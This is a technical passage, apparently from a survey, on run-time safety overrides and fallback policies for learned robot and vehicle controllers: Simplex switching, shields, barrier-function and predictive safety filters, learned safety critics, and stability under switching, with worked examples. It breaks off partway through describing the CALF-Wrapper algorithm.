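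The alternative is to rank the policies in advance and use the first one whose chance of success is above a set threshold. Suppose continuing a flip has a 97 per cent chance of avoiding a fall and abandoning it has a 98 per cent chance. A best-of-n combination that compares these chances abandons the flip, while a controller that ranks continuing first carries on if 97 per cent is above its threshold. This method needs a threshold for each policy, but it does not require deciding how much a flip is worth relative to a camera. No theorem guarantees that it performs as well as its best member, so its performance depends on the thresholds and has to be measured.

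*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Viability-Aware Policy Selection (VAPS), a controller of this kind for acrobatic robots. The robot performs flips lasting only one or two seconds with a nominal policy, a neural network trained to follow a recorded human movement. The training simulator ended each run as soon as the robot strayed from that movement, so the nominal policy was never trained to recover.

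VAPS has two fallbacks. The abort policy gives up the flip and tries to land upright on both feet. The protective-fall policy allows a fall but tries to keep large forces away from the head, hands and joints. Ju and colleagues trained both in simulation from states that the nominal policy had reached under random disturbances, so the training covered the kinds of states where the fallbacks have to take over. They gave extra weight to the difficult states in flight and during landing.

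The controller decides with two predictors, one for the nominal policy and one for the abort policy. Each estimates its policy's viability, the probability that the robot will not fall within the next H steps if it follows that policy:

$$V_i^H(s) = \Pr(\text{no fall within } H \text{ steps} \mid s, \pi_i).$$

A fall means any part of the robot except its feet touches the ground. H is 50 steps, or one second. The predictors are neural networks that receive the last 20 observations, covering 0.4 seconds. Training gives more weight to errors about the near future. Ju and colleagues found that the choice of training states mattered more than the type of network, the length of the history and the sensors combined. The predictors worked best when the training states matched those in which the controller would use them.

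At every step, VAPS applies this rule:

$$\pi = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{nominal}} & \text{if } \hat V_{\text{nominal}} > 0.2, \\ \pi_{\text{abort}} & \text{if } \hat V_{\text{nominal}} \le 0.2 \text{ and } \hat V_{\text{abort}} > 0.87, \\ \pi_{\text{protect}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The robot can move down this list during a flip but never back up, so it can't alternate between policies as the robot in the corridor does. If it starts to abort and the abort policy's viability falls too low, it switches to the protective fall.

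Ju and colleagues chose the thresholds by experiment, allowing false alarms in at most 1 per cent of a set of stable test runs. They chose 0.2 because at that setting the predictor's output separates good flips from bad ones with few false alarms, not because they consider an 80 per cent risk of falling acceptable.

The two fallbacks work in different ranges of disturbance. Under the strongest disturbances tested, the nominal policy completed only 15 per cent of its flips. From the states at handover, the abort policy still landed upright in 62 per cent of cases, and the protective fall kept the head off the ground in 96 per cent. The predictor for the nominal policy detected 91.7 per cent of falls, on average 0.42 seconds ahead. Predictors modelled on an earlier method, SafeFall, detected 79 to 86 per cent, between 0.21 and 0.32 seconds ahead, at similar false-alarm rates. The extra warning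 time matters because the abort policy has to act before the robot lands.

In the main simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid did front flips under random disturbances. The baselines included controllers with only one of the fallbacks and single networks trained to do everything. The last column covers only the runs that ended in a fall.

| Controller | Flip completed | Head contact | Hand contact | Fall | Mean peak force on head |
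|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy only | 62.1% | 27.7% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 955 N |
| Nominal and abort | 59.6% | 5.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 1,076 N |
| Nominal and protective fall | 59.6% | 2.0% | 11.8% | 40.4% | 22 N |
| VAPS, one choice at the alarm | 59.6% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 26.2% | 62 N |
| VAPS, full version | 59.6% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 26.1% | 29 N |
| Single network with damage penalties | 61.9% | 24.0% | 36.1% | 37.9% | 847 N |
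| Single network copying VAPS, lowest head contact | 56.3% | 10.1% | 39.7% | 42.3% | 327 N |

Compared with the nominal policy alone, the full version cut head contact from 27.7 to 1.6 per cent of flips but completed 2.5 fewer flips per hundred. That loss is about 4 per cent of the flips that would have succeeded, well above the 1 per cent limit on false alarms. Most of the difference is probably because the limit applied to stable runs, while these runs included stronger disturbances.

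VAPS keeps the full benefit of protecting the head but only part of the benefit of preventing falls, although Ju and colleagues conclude that it retains the benefits of both fallbacks. In 1,000 flips, the robot would fall 74 times and hit its head 50 times with only the abort policy, compared with 261 falls and 16 head impacts with full VAPS. Full VAPS therefore avoids 34 head impacts but adds about 187 falls. That trade is worthwhile if the head carries expensive cameras and a controlled fall does little damage, but not if every fall needs an afternoon of repairs.

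The extra falls come from the abort predictor. The controller raises an alarm in about 40 flips out of 100. Only about 7 of these end in a fall when the abort policy is used on its own, compared with 26 under VAPS. So in roughly 19 flips out of 100, VAPS makes the robot fall when the abort policy could have landed it upright. These false alarms at the second decision are common because the threshold of 0.87 is strict. A lower threshold would presumably reduce them but allow a few more blows to the head.

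Ju and colleagues also trained single networks to test whether VAPS needs separate policies. They trained one to complete the flip while avoiding damage and tried eight weights for the damage penalty, but none reduced head contact by more than about four percentage points. They trained others to copy a perfect version of VAPS, which tried every policy in simulation at each alarm and used one that succeeded. The copy that protected the head best still hit it in 10.1 per cent of flips and fell more often than the nominal policy. Giving the copies a memory of recent observations helped little. According to Ju and colleagues, these networks learned how to fall but not when to give up the flip. They built all the methods they compared with VAPS themselves, so another team might do better with a single network, but the gap between these networks and VAPS is large.

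VAPS also worked well with a second robot and with poorly trained policies. In simulated side flips by a LimX Oli humanoid, it reduced head contact from 15.5 to 1.1 per cent and falls from 19.3 to 9.1 per cent, while completed flips dropped from 80.7 to 79.2 per cent. Ju and colleagues also attached it to 16 snapshots of a nominal policy from different points in training, some still poor at flipping. They had to retrain only the nominal predictor, and VAPS protected the head throughout without reducing the snapshots' success. At handover, all the networks together take only 0.29 of the 20 milliseconds available for each step.

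There were few trials on the physical LimX Oli. In 13 side flips, eight good and five bad, the nominal predictor classified every flip correctly and raised its alarm about half a second ahead. With so few flips, the true rates could still be as high as 31 per cent for false alarms and 45 per cent for misses, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Ju and colleagues also triggered each fallback manually in the middle of a flip. The abort policy landed the robot on its feet in 17 of 19 trials. The protective fall protected the head and hands in 12 of 16, a lower rate than its simulated results would suggest.

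For the complete controller, they ran 18 trials with the nominal threshold raised to 0.3 so that the fallbacks would act more often:

| Policies used in the trial | Trials | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal only | 2 | 2 |
| Nominal, then abort | 10 | 9 |
| Nominal, then abort, then protective fall | 4 | 3 |
| Nominal, then protective fall | 2 | 1 |

In total, 15 of 18 trials succeeded, or 83 per cent, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 96 per cent. A trial counted as a success if the last policy in use achieved its own aim, so a fall that protected the head and hands counted. Ju and colleagues did not compare the complete controller with a single fallback on the physical robot, so the evidence that two fallbacks are better than one comes from simulation.

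## Overriding a learned action that crosses a safety threshold

A coverage test on states cannot catch dangerous actions in familiar states, such as running the tank's pump at 65 cubic metres, so the controller also checks each action. At every control step, the learned policy proposes an action and a monitor estimates its consequences. If the estimated risk exceeds the safety threshold, the override either substitutes the fallback policy's action or corrects the proposed one, for example by halving a commanded speed.

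*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this kind of override as separating capability from authority. The learned controller provides the capability, but its commands reach the machine only while a run-time check permits it. The guarantees such a check can provide depend on what the engineers know about the machine.

### Recoverable states and braking distance

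Suppose a car drives at 10 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback policy brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the brakes take effect 0.2 seconds after the switch. The car covers 2 metres during the delay and another 10 while braking, so the controller must switch while the obstacle is at least 12 metres away. For a speed v, a delay $t_d$ and a deceleration b, the distance needed is

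$$d_{\min}(v) = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 20 metres a second, this gives 4 + 40 = 44 metres.

The fallback policy can keep the car safe from any combination of distance and speed with $d \ge d_{\min}(v)$. These are the car's recoverable states, and the override has to act before the car leaves them. No single distance works as a threshold at every speed. A threshold of 12 metres would let a car travelling at 20 metres a second hit the obstacle at about 18 metres a second. A threshold of 44 metres would make a car travelling at 10 metres a second brake 32 metres too early.

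The right threshold also depends on what the fallback can do. If the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 27 metres to stop from the lower speed. If the fallback took over at 12 metres, the car would still hit the obstacle at nearly 8 metres per second. A fallback that steers can sometimes take over later than one that brakes. With a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the car moves 2 metres to the side in one second. If that clears the obstacle and the next lane is free, a car travelling at 20 metres per second could wait until it is 24 metres away.

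The monitor has to check the state that the learned action leads to, because switching one step later may be too late. Suppose the car chooses an action every 0.1 seconds and is 13 metres from the obstacle at 10 metres a second. Holding its speed would bring it to 12 metres, which is still recoverable, so the action passes. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared would bring it to 11.99 metres at a speed of 10.2, from which it needs 12.44 metres to stop. The override therefore brakes at once. Writing f(s,a,w) for the next state under a disturbance w and R for the set of recoverable states, the learned action passes if

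$$f(s, \pi_L(s), w) \in R \quad \text{for every disturbance } w \text{ considered possible}.$$

Measurement errors require an extra margin. If the distance reading may be 1 metre too high, the speed reading may be 0.5 metres per second too low, and braking may be as weak as 4.5 metres per second squared, a car that measures its speed as 10 metres per second needs 1 + 2.1 + 12.25 ≈ 15.4 metres.

### Switching to a verified controller

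The Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001, pairs a high-performance controller that nobody has verified with a simpler one that engineers have. A decision module switches to the simpler controller before the machine can leave the recoverable set. If Reach(s,a) contains every state that the machine could enter before the next decision, the rule is

$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_L(s) & \text{if } \mathrm{Reach}(s, \pi_L(s)) \subseteq R, \\ \pi_F(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

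*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the Simplex design to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers certify the decision module and the simpler controller in advance, while the advanced controller needs no certificate. This makes Simplex attractive for neural networks, which are hard to verify.

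Engineers usually find the switching boundary in one of two ways. They can solve linear matrix inequalities, which yields an ellipsoid of safe states that the simpler controller never leaves. Or they can use reachability analysis, which computes an outer estimate of all the states the machine could enter. Both methods are conservative, because the ellipsoid usually omits some recoverable states and the outer estimate includes states the machine cannot reach. A car using either method would start braking somewhat earlier than necessary.

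Switching away from the advanced controller too early wastes its performance. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) measured this on a realistic simulated microgrid with several energy sources and a neural controller. The combined controller kept the microgrid within its safety limits even when attackers manipulated the neural controller's inputs. It switched only a short time before a violation would have become unavoidable. This keeps the neural controller in control longer but leaves little room for errors in the microgrid model.

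If a fallback is itself an optimisation program or a neural network, it is difficult to prove in advance that it works from every state in a large set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) reports a disagreement about whether such a proof is necessary. One school of thought requires extensive verification of the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, while another assumes nothing about the fallback.

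*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks at run time can replace an advance proof that the fallback is safe. At each moment, the machine needs only one concrete plan that the controller has checked against a model, rather than a fallback that works everywhere. In one case study, the method used neural networks to provably prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The fallback no longer has to be trusted, but the proof still depends on an accurate model of the aircraft.

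Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that, in the traditional design, the simpler controller keeps control permanently after a switch. They add a way to return control to the neural network. The decision module in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) can also switch in both directions.

### Shields computed from a model

Alshiekh and colleagues use an algorithm to compute the override, which they call a shield. Engineers supply a formal specification and an abstraction, a simplified finite model of everything the environment might do. Part of the specification for their 100-litre tank is

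$$G(\text{level} > 0) \,\wedge\, G(\text{level} < 100) \,\wedge\, G\bigl((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\bigr).$$

G means "at all times" and X means "one second later". The last part requires the valve to stay closed for at least three seconds after it closes.

The algorithm treats control as a game between the controller and the environment. The controller loses if it ever violates the specification. The winning region W contains the states from which the controller can avoid losing, whatever the environment does. These are the recoverable states for the best possible fallback, which the algorithm computes along with W.

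It finds W by elimination. Suppose a car on a strip of cells moves as many cells each second as its speed, and can then change its speed by one. At speed 3, the first pass removes states with fewer than three free cells ahead, because the next move causes a crash. The second pass removes states with three or four free cells, because the car would have at most one cell left at speed 2. The third removes states with five, because the car would use up its last two cells at speed 2 and still be moving at speed 1. Further passes remove nothing more at speed 3, so the car needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 free cells. The shield then applies the rule

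$$\text{shield}(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \text{ is certain to lead to } W, \\ a' & \text{otherwise, where } a' \text{ is certain to lead to } W. \end{cases}$$

For the 100-litre tank, the game has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second. The shield forces the valve open when the water is low and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres, because once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can leave.

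The learned policy can also give the shield a ranked list of actions. The shield then takes the first safe one, so an override often reduces performance less than switching to an arbitrary safe action would.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on a simulated car that learned to drive around a block. At each step, the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, so it needed about 23 pixels to turn parallel to a wall. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The car never crashed with the shield, but without it the car was still crashing at the end of the simulation. The shield took two seconds to compute because its abstraction omitted everything irrelevant to hitting a wall.

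*Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as minimally interfering, meaning that they intervene only if the system would otherwise violate its specification. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, a shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation under the abstraction, however unlikely. In the report's 100-cubic-metre tank, running the pump when the tank holds 61 cubic metres causes an overflow about once in 800 hours. A 1 per cent threshold would allow the pump to run at that level and up to about 62.8 cubic metres. A shield would block the pump at every level above 60, which would reduce water pressure somewhat.

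The guarantee holds only while the environment conforms to the abstraction. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, this counts as a win for the controller in the game. In the construction Alshiekh and colleagues describe, the shield would then allow every action from that point on. An engineer should therefore treat any observed departure from the abstraction as an alarm and hand control to a different fallback.

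### Making the smallest safe correction

Full braking is an excessive response to an action that is only slightly too fast. A safety filter instead looks for the safe action closest to the learned one. One kind uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. If u is the action, $u_L$ the learned action and $\dot h$ the rate at which h changes, the filter solves

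$$\min_u \;\lVert u - u_L \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \gamma\, h(x) \ge 0.$$

The constraint limits how fast the machine may approach the edge, and this limit shrinks to zero as the machine gets there. Here γ sets how quickly the machine may approach and is not a discount factor.

Hirshberg, Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Safety Considerations in Deep Control Policies with Safety Barrier Certificates Under Uncertainty*, put such a filter around a neural network that flies a racing drone through gates. They left the network itself unchanged. Their function is $h = d^2 - R^2$, where d is the distance to the gate's frame and R a safety radius. For a drone flying straight at the frame, the constraint limits the speed to

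$$v \le \frac{\gamma\,(d^2 - R^2)}{2d}.$$

With γ = 4 and a radius of 0.5 metres, the limit is 3.75 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, 1.5 at 1 metre and zero at 0.5 metres. If the network commands 3 metres per second forwards and 1 sideways at a distance of 1 metre, the filter reduces the forward speed to 1.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

The formula assumes that the drone can change its velocity instantly. At a distance of 10 metres, the same settings allow a speed of almost 20 metres per second. To stay within the limit as it approached, the drone would have to decelerate at about 40 metres per second squared, roughly four times the acceleration of gravity. Hirshberg and colleagues account for differences between the formula and the real drone with a bounded error term, so the guarantee holds only if the bound is large enough. A smaller γ makes this condition easier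 to satisfy but slows the drone down.

The filter handles uncertain sensing in a similar way. A neural network estimates where the gate is, and the filter enlarges the gate to include every position within the assumed error. In simulated races, the filtered policy was safer than the original and did better at the task, with larger differences on harder tracks. The experiments did not include a physical drone.

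A predictive safety filter searches for a whole plan instead of checking a rate of approach. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, write the basic version as

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_L - u_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i \in \mathbb{X},\;\; u_i \in \mathbb{U},\;\; x_N \in \mathcal{S}.$$

The action $u_0$ must start an $N$-step plan that keeps the states within the limits $\mathbb{X}$ and the actions within $\mathbb{U}$. The plan must end in a set $\mathcal{S}$ where a known controller can keep the machine safe.

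Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres from an obstacle, and its action is updated once a second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, without delay. The learned policy outputs an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. A Simplex controller would brake fully, because after a second of accelerating the car could no longer stop in time. The filter would only reduce the acceleration to zero. After a second at constant speed, the car would have 10 metres left, which is the distance it needs to stop.

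The smallest correction therefore leaves no safety margin. If the brakes deliver only 4.5 metres per second squared, the filtered car hits the obstacle at about 3 metres per second, whereas the Simplex car stops with almost 9 metres to spare. Wabersich and Zeilinger's full version adds a margin by surrounding the planned path with a tube that widens with each step. It tightens the limits on the planned path so that the true path stays within the original limits with a chosen probability.

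Their basic version also restricts plans to states and actions where the model is accurate, which is effectively a coverage test applied to the model instead of the learned policy. They illustrated the method on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without overshooting. The method started with only a little data from around the pendulum's hanging position.

### What the guarantees assume

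| Method | Model | Disturbances | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Accurate enough to verify the fallback or its current plan | Within the bounds used in the verification | Errors within the switching margin |
| Shield | An abstraction that includes everything the environment can do | Any behaviour in the abstraction, likely or not | Correct inputs to the shield |
| Barrier-function filter for the drone | Simplified motion with a bounded error | Bounded | Bounded position error, with a gate always in view |
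| Predictive safety filter | A known form with uncertain parameters, estimated from data | None beyond the uncertain parameters | Exact measurement of the current state |

These assumptions limit the guarantees more than the mathematics does. If the tank's pipe leaks, a proof that assumes no leak is still correct but no longer applies to that tank. If the car's distance sensor is stuck at 50 metres, the monitor keeps passing the learned action until the car hits the obstacle. An engineer can widen the bounds to include leaks or large sensor errors, but this shrinks the recoverable set and makes the override act more often.

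### When no safe action exists

If the assumptions hold and the machine starts in a recoverable state, the fallback always has a safe action. But suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres a second, with the original brakes and delay. The car needs 44 metres to stop, so braking cannot prevent a collision. Braking still reduces the impact speed to about 12 metres a second and removes 65 per cent of the car's kinetic energy. Engineers must specify what the override does when every action fails its test. Otherwise, a filter's optimisation program may return no solution and leave the previous command in force.

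Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter keeps its last successful plan as a fallback. If it can't find a new plan of the usual N steps, it searches for one that is a step shorter, which exists because the rest of the old plan still works. After N steps without a new full-length plan, the controller for the final safe set takes over. This procedure requires the old plan to remain safe, so it helps if the search fails in an unchanged situation but not if a pedestrian appears in the car's path.

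In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) address states that a predictive filter cannot handle, noting that minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation that penalises violations of the limits instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. Under their assumptions, it brings the machine back towards states where the original filter works. They demonstrated it on numerical examples.

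If an optimisation can violate safety limits in exchange for a penalty, its designers must decide how bad each violation is. If leaving the lane and hitting a pedestrian both count only as crossing a limit by half a metre, the optimisation will not favour leaving the lane. A Simplex controller avoids this decision because its fallback acts regardless of how bad each violation is, but it therefore brakes in a straight line even if steering would do less harm.

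### Learned safety critics

Robots that handle objects from camera images seldom have a model that is accurate enough for these methods. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, derive a guarantee without one. They begin with a safe base policy whose violation rate they bound through test runs. A thousand runs without a violation show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. The new policy may then choose any action at most α times as often as the base policy does, which gives the bound

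$$\epsilon_{\text{task}} = \epsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^{T}$$

for runs of T steps. With α = 1.01, the bound is 0.8 per cent for 100 steps, but for 1,000 steps it exceeds 100 per cent and says nothing. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that the bound suits short tasks best.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, give up the formal guarantee and learn the risk from data. Before the robot starts on its task, they collect recordings of violations, for example by steering it towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot had to lift one block without toppling others, the recordings contained 20,000 steps, 363 of them with violations. They use this data to train a safety critic,

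$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\bigr],$$

where c is 1 in a violating state and 0 otherwise. If the critic's estimate for the learned action exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, a recovery policy acts instead. Thananjeyan and colleagues train this policy to reduce the same estimate, and both it and the critic continue to learn during operation. The critic learns from runs of the combined controller, so its estimate reflects what the recovery policy can still prevent.

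The discount and the threshold together determine how early the override can act. A certain violation k steps ahead contributes $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$ to the estimate. On a physical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05. Since 0.55⁵ is just above 0.05 and 0.55⁶ is below it, even a perfect critic's estimate would exceed the threshold at most five steps before a certain violation. For a violation with a probability of 50 per cent, the limit is three steps. Those settings would trigger the override too late for the braking car, which needs 2.2 seconds to stop from 10 metres a second, or 22 steps at ten decisions a second.

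Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods that train a single policy to balance the task against safety. They measured successes per violation during training, adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. In the physical test, a surgical robot guided by an overhead camera had to bring its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio there was 3 times that of the next best method, over three runs per method.

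Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. In the block-lifting task, it was active in 95 to 98 per cent of violations, so the critic had raised an alarm but the robot still toppled a block. They find this encouraging because the alarm could call a human supervisor instead. A supervisor could help only if the alarm came early enough, and the count does not separate late alarms from poor recovery actions. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not active in any of the violations, so the critic had missed them all.

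The main objection to learned critics is that they can be wrong in the same unfamiliar states as the policy they supervise, as the tank's safety critic was when it missed those alarms at 10 cubic metres.

### A second threshold for uncertainty

*SEVI*, which Shithil and Liu presented in October 2026, answers this objection with a critic that estimates its own uncertainty as well as the risk. The network outputs four numbers for each state and action: m, ν, α and β. It computes the risk and the uncertainty as

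$$\hat Q_{\text{risk}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

The number ν represents the strength of the evidence for m, and α and β describe the variance. The recovery policy acts if either result reaches its threshold:

$$\hat Q_{\text{risk}} \ge \tau_{\text{risk}} \quad \text{or} \quad \sigma^2_{\text{epi}} \ge \tau_{\text{epi}}.$$

On the physical robot, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. If m = 0, α = 3 and β = 1, the estimated risk is 0.5, which is below its threshold. With strong evidence (ν = 10), the uncertainty is 0.05 and the learned action passes. When the evidence is weak (ν = 1), the estimated risk is the same, but the uncertainty rises to 0.5 and the recovery policy takes over.

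In the physical test, a Franka Research 3 arm had to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a motherboard. Entering a forbidden region of the motherboard or pressing too hard counted as an unsafe event. Shithil and Liu trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions, then tested each final policy in 50 attempts. They set SEVI's thresholds beforehand using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. All versions with an override used the same recovery policy, trained on 200 human demonstrations of moving the arm away from near-failures, so the comparison isolates the decision to intervene.

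| Method | Success of final policy | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| No override | 71% | 56 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI's critic, risk threshold only | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI, both thresholds | 83% | 15 |

The second threshold halved the number of unsafe events, a difference much larger than the variation between sessions. It also raised the success rate, so the extra check did not just make the robot too cautious to learn. In simulation, SEVI reduced unsafe events compared with an ordinary critic by 30 per cent in a task with stacked blocks but by only 13 per cent in one with a nut and a peg. On the USB task, an unsafe event still occurred about every 12 minutes of training. Shithil and Liu counted these events while the policy was learning, so the figures do not give the rate for a finished policy.

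A separate test measured how well the critic recognised unsafe runs. On the USB task, SEVI detected 82 per cent of them under familiar conditions and 57 per cent when Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and changed the layout of the cables. A version without the uncertainty threshold detected 54 per cent under the changed conditions. The threshold made a larger difference to false alarms, reducing them from 36 to 9 per cent of safe runs.

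The second threshold alone cannot explain that drop, since an additional reason to intervene can only add alarms, so the two versions presumably also used different risk thresholds. A separate test for unfamiliar states may allow a less strict risk threshold, which would explain the result, but the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

Shithil and Liu trained SEVI's critic on 10, 50 and 100 per cent of 200 recordings from one region where failures occurred, and its uncertainty there fell as the data increased. But the same network produces both the risk and the uncertainty, and its training can penalise unjustified confidence only in situations that the data contain. In a new kind of situation, it can still output a low risk estimate and strong evidence for it. This is in effect what happened in the 43 per cent of unsafe runs that SEVI missed after fairly mild changes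 to the scene.

An ensemble of separately trained critics has a similar weakness and detected only 43 per cent of the unsafe runs under the changed conditions. Shithil and Liu also note that SEVI is faster, taking 2.6 milliseconds per decision compared with the ensemble's 8.2. The difference matters little on a robot that acts every 100 milliseconds, so better detection is the stronger reason to prefer SEVI here.

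Even a correct alarm helps only if the recovery policy can handle the state. SEVI's recovery policy learned from demonstrations near known failures, so when an unfamiliar state triggers the alarm, control passes to another learned policy that may not have been trained there either. Shithil and Liu claim no formal guarantee and propose closer integration with formally constrained methods as future work. For the USB task, a simple step in that direction could be a fixed limit on contact force, which the arm already measures. The limit could stop the arm from pressing harder even when the critic detects no risk.

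## Switching to the fallback and back

The completed controller applies its rule at every step, so it can return to the learned policy as soon as the state passes both tests again. On a gusty day, a drone's controller might switch back and forth several times a minute. Testing the learned and fallback policies separately does not show whether this switching works, because two policies that can each bring a machine to rest on its own can make it unstable when they alternate.

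### How two stable policies can be unstable together

Suppose a drone has to hover above a mark on the ground. Let x be its horizontal distance from the mark in metres, negative on the far side, and v its speed. The learned policy corrects errors gently and the fallback policy firmly, by commanding the accelerations

$$a_L = -x - 0.14\,v, \qquad a_F = -4x - 0.28\,v.$$

Both policies act like a spring with a little friction. Under either one alone, the drone swings back and forth across the mark, crossing it about 20 per cent slower each time, until it comes to rest.

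The controller treats positions more than 5 centimetres from the mark as unfamiliar. To avoid false alarms, it starts the fallback only after the drone has been that far away for 1.5 seconds, and it returns to the learned policy once the drone is back at the mark. If the drone passes the mark at 1 metre a second, the learned policy's weak pull lets it drift out to 0.9 metres, which takes 1.5 seconds. The fallback then pulls it back more strongly, so it reaches the mark at 1.6 metres a second. The learned policy takes over again there, and after five of these swings, or about 12 seconds, the drone crosses the mark at more than 10 metres a second.

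If the fallback acted on the way out and the learned policy on the way back, the speed would instead fall by 60 per cent at each pass. The same two policies can steady the drone or throw it off course, depending only on when the controller switches. This is a version of a standard example in switched-systems theory, which studies systems that change between several laws of motion. *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) distinguishes stability under arbitrary switching from stability under constrained switching, for example with a minimum time between switches, and the drone needs a constraint of this kind.

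### Separate thresholds, minimum times and one-way switches

One remedy is hysteresis, which uses one threshold for leaving the learned policy and a stricter one for returning to it. The tank's hand-built rule controls its pump the same way, starting it below 30 cubic metres and stopping it only above 50. With a single threshold, the controller would switch between the learned policy and the fallback at almost every step when the score fluctuates around that threshold.

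It is better to set the two hysteresis thresholds on $E = 4x^2 + v^2$, which never rises under the fallback policy, than on the drone's position. Position thresholds would not be enough because the drone can pass the mark at high speed with a position error of zero. Suppose the fallback takes over when E reaches 1 and hands back control when E has fallen to 0.25. Under the learned policy, $x^2 + v^2$ never rises, and E is at most four times that sum, so E stays below 1 after the handback unless a new gust arrives. The fallback keeps control for about 5 seconds after each alarm, the time it takes to halve the swing.

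Engineers can also set a minimum time in each mode, called a dwell time. One cycle of switching can at most roughly double the drone's swing. Friction meanwhile shrinks it by a factor of $e^{-0.07t}$ in t seconds under the learned policy and $e^{-0.14t}$ under the fallback. If the controller stays in each mode for at least τ seconds, the swing shrinks overall when

$$2\,e^{-(0.07+0.14)\tau} < 1,$$

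so τ must exceed about 3.3 seconds. But a minimum time for the learned policy would stop the fallback from acting at once in an emergency. If the minimum applies only to the fallback, it has to be about 5 seconds. With one false alarm a minute, the fallback would then fly the drone unnecessarily for 8 per cent of the time.

*A general stability criterion for switched linear systems having stable and unstable subsystems* (2009) credits Morse and Hespanha with a looser condition based on average dwell time. Only the average interval between switches must exceed a limit, so the controller may switch twice in quick succession if it waits longer at other times.

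These calculations assume that the learned policy is itself stable, which engineers often cannot show. *A Simple Loop Dwell Time Approach for Stability of Switched Systems* (2017) therefore adds a flee time, the longest permitted stay in an unstable mode. Suppose a machine has a single error that grows at a rate of 0.1 per second under the learned policy and shrinks at 0.2 per second under the fallback. If the learned policy acts for at most η seconds at a time and the fallback for at least τ, the error shrinks overall when

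$$0.1\,\eta - 0.2\,\tau < 0.$$

Four seconds of the learned policy require more than two seconds of the fallback, so the machine can spend most of its time under an unstable policy and still settle. The calculation is harder when several quantities influence each other, because a handover can itself enlarge the error, as it did for the drone. For systems with two such quantities, Tripathi and Agarwal (2021) derive the required dwell time from a given flee time in *Stability of Bimodal Planar Switched Linear Systems with Both Stable and Unstable Subsystems*.

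A one-way switch, like the one in the humanoid's flip controller, prevents alternation between the learned policy and the fallback. However, a single false alarm disables the learned policy for the rest of the task, which is a bigger problem in longer tasks. If a controller acts ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 steps, it switches to the fallback after 100 seconds on average. That hardly matters in a flip of one or two seconds, but the fallback would be in control for most of a twenty-minute flight.

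### The CALF-Wrapper rule

CALF-Wrapper, which Malaniya and colleagues described in November 2026, lets the controller return to the learned policy many times but not indefinitely. CALF stands for "Critic as Lyapunov Function", because the method uses the critic to measure progress. It is meant for tasks where a machine must reach a goal set and stay there, such as bringing a drone to rest over a mark. It needs a trained policy with its critic and a fallback policy that reliably reaches the goal, but no model of the machine or further training.

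The engineer chooses a required improvement ν, an initial chance p of trusting the learned policy anyway, and a factor λ by which this chance shrinks at every step. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Before the first action, evaluate the critic in the starting state and store the result as the best value so far, $v^\dagger$.
2. At each step t, draw a random number U between 0 and 1.
3. If the state is in the goal set, use the fallback policy and leave $v^\dagger$ unchanged.
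4. Otherwise, evaluate the critic. If the result is at least $v^\dagger + \nu$, use the learned policy and store the result as the new $v^\dagger$.
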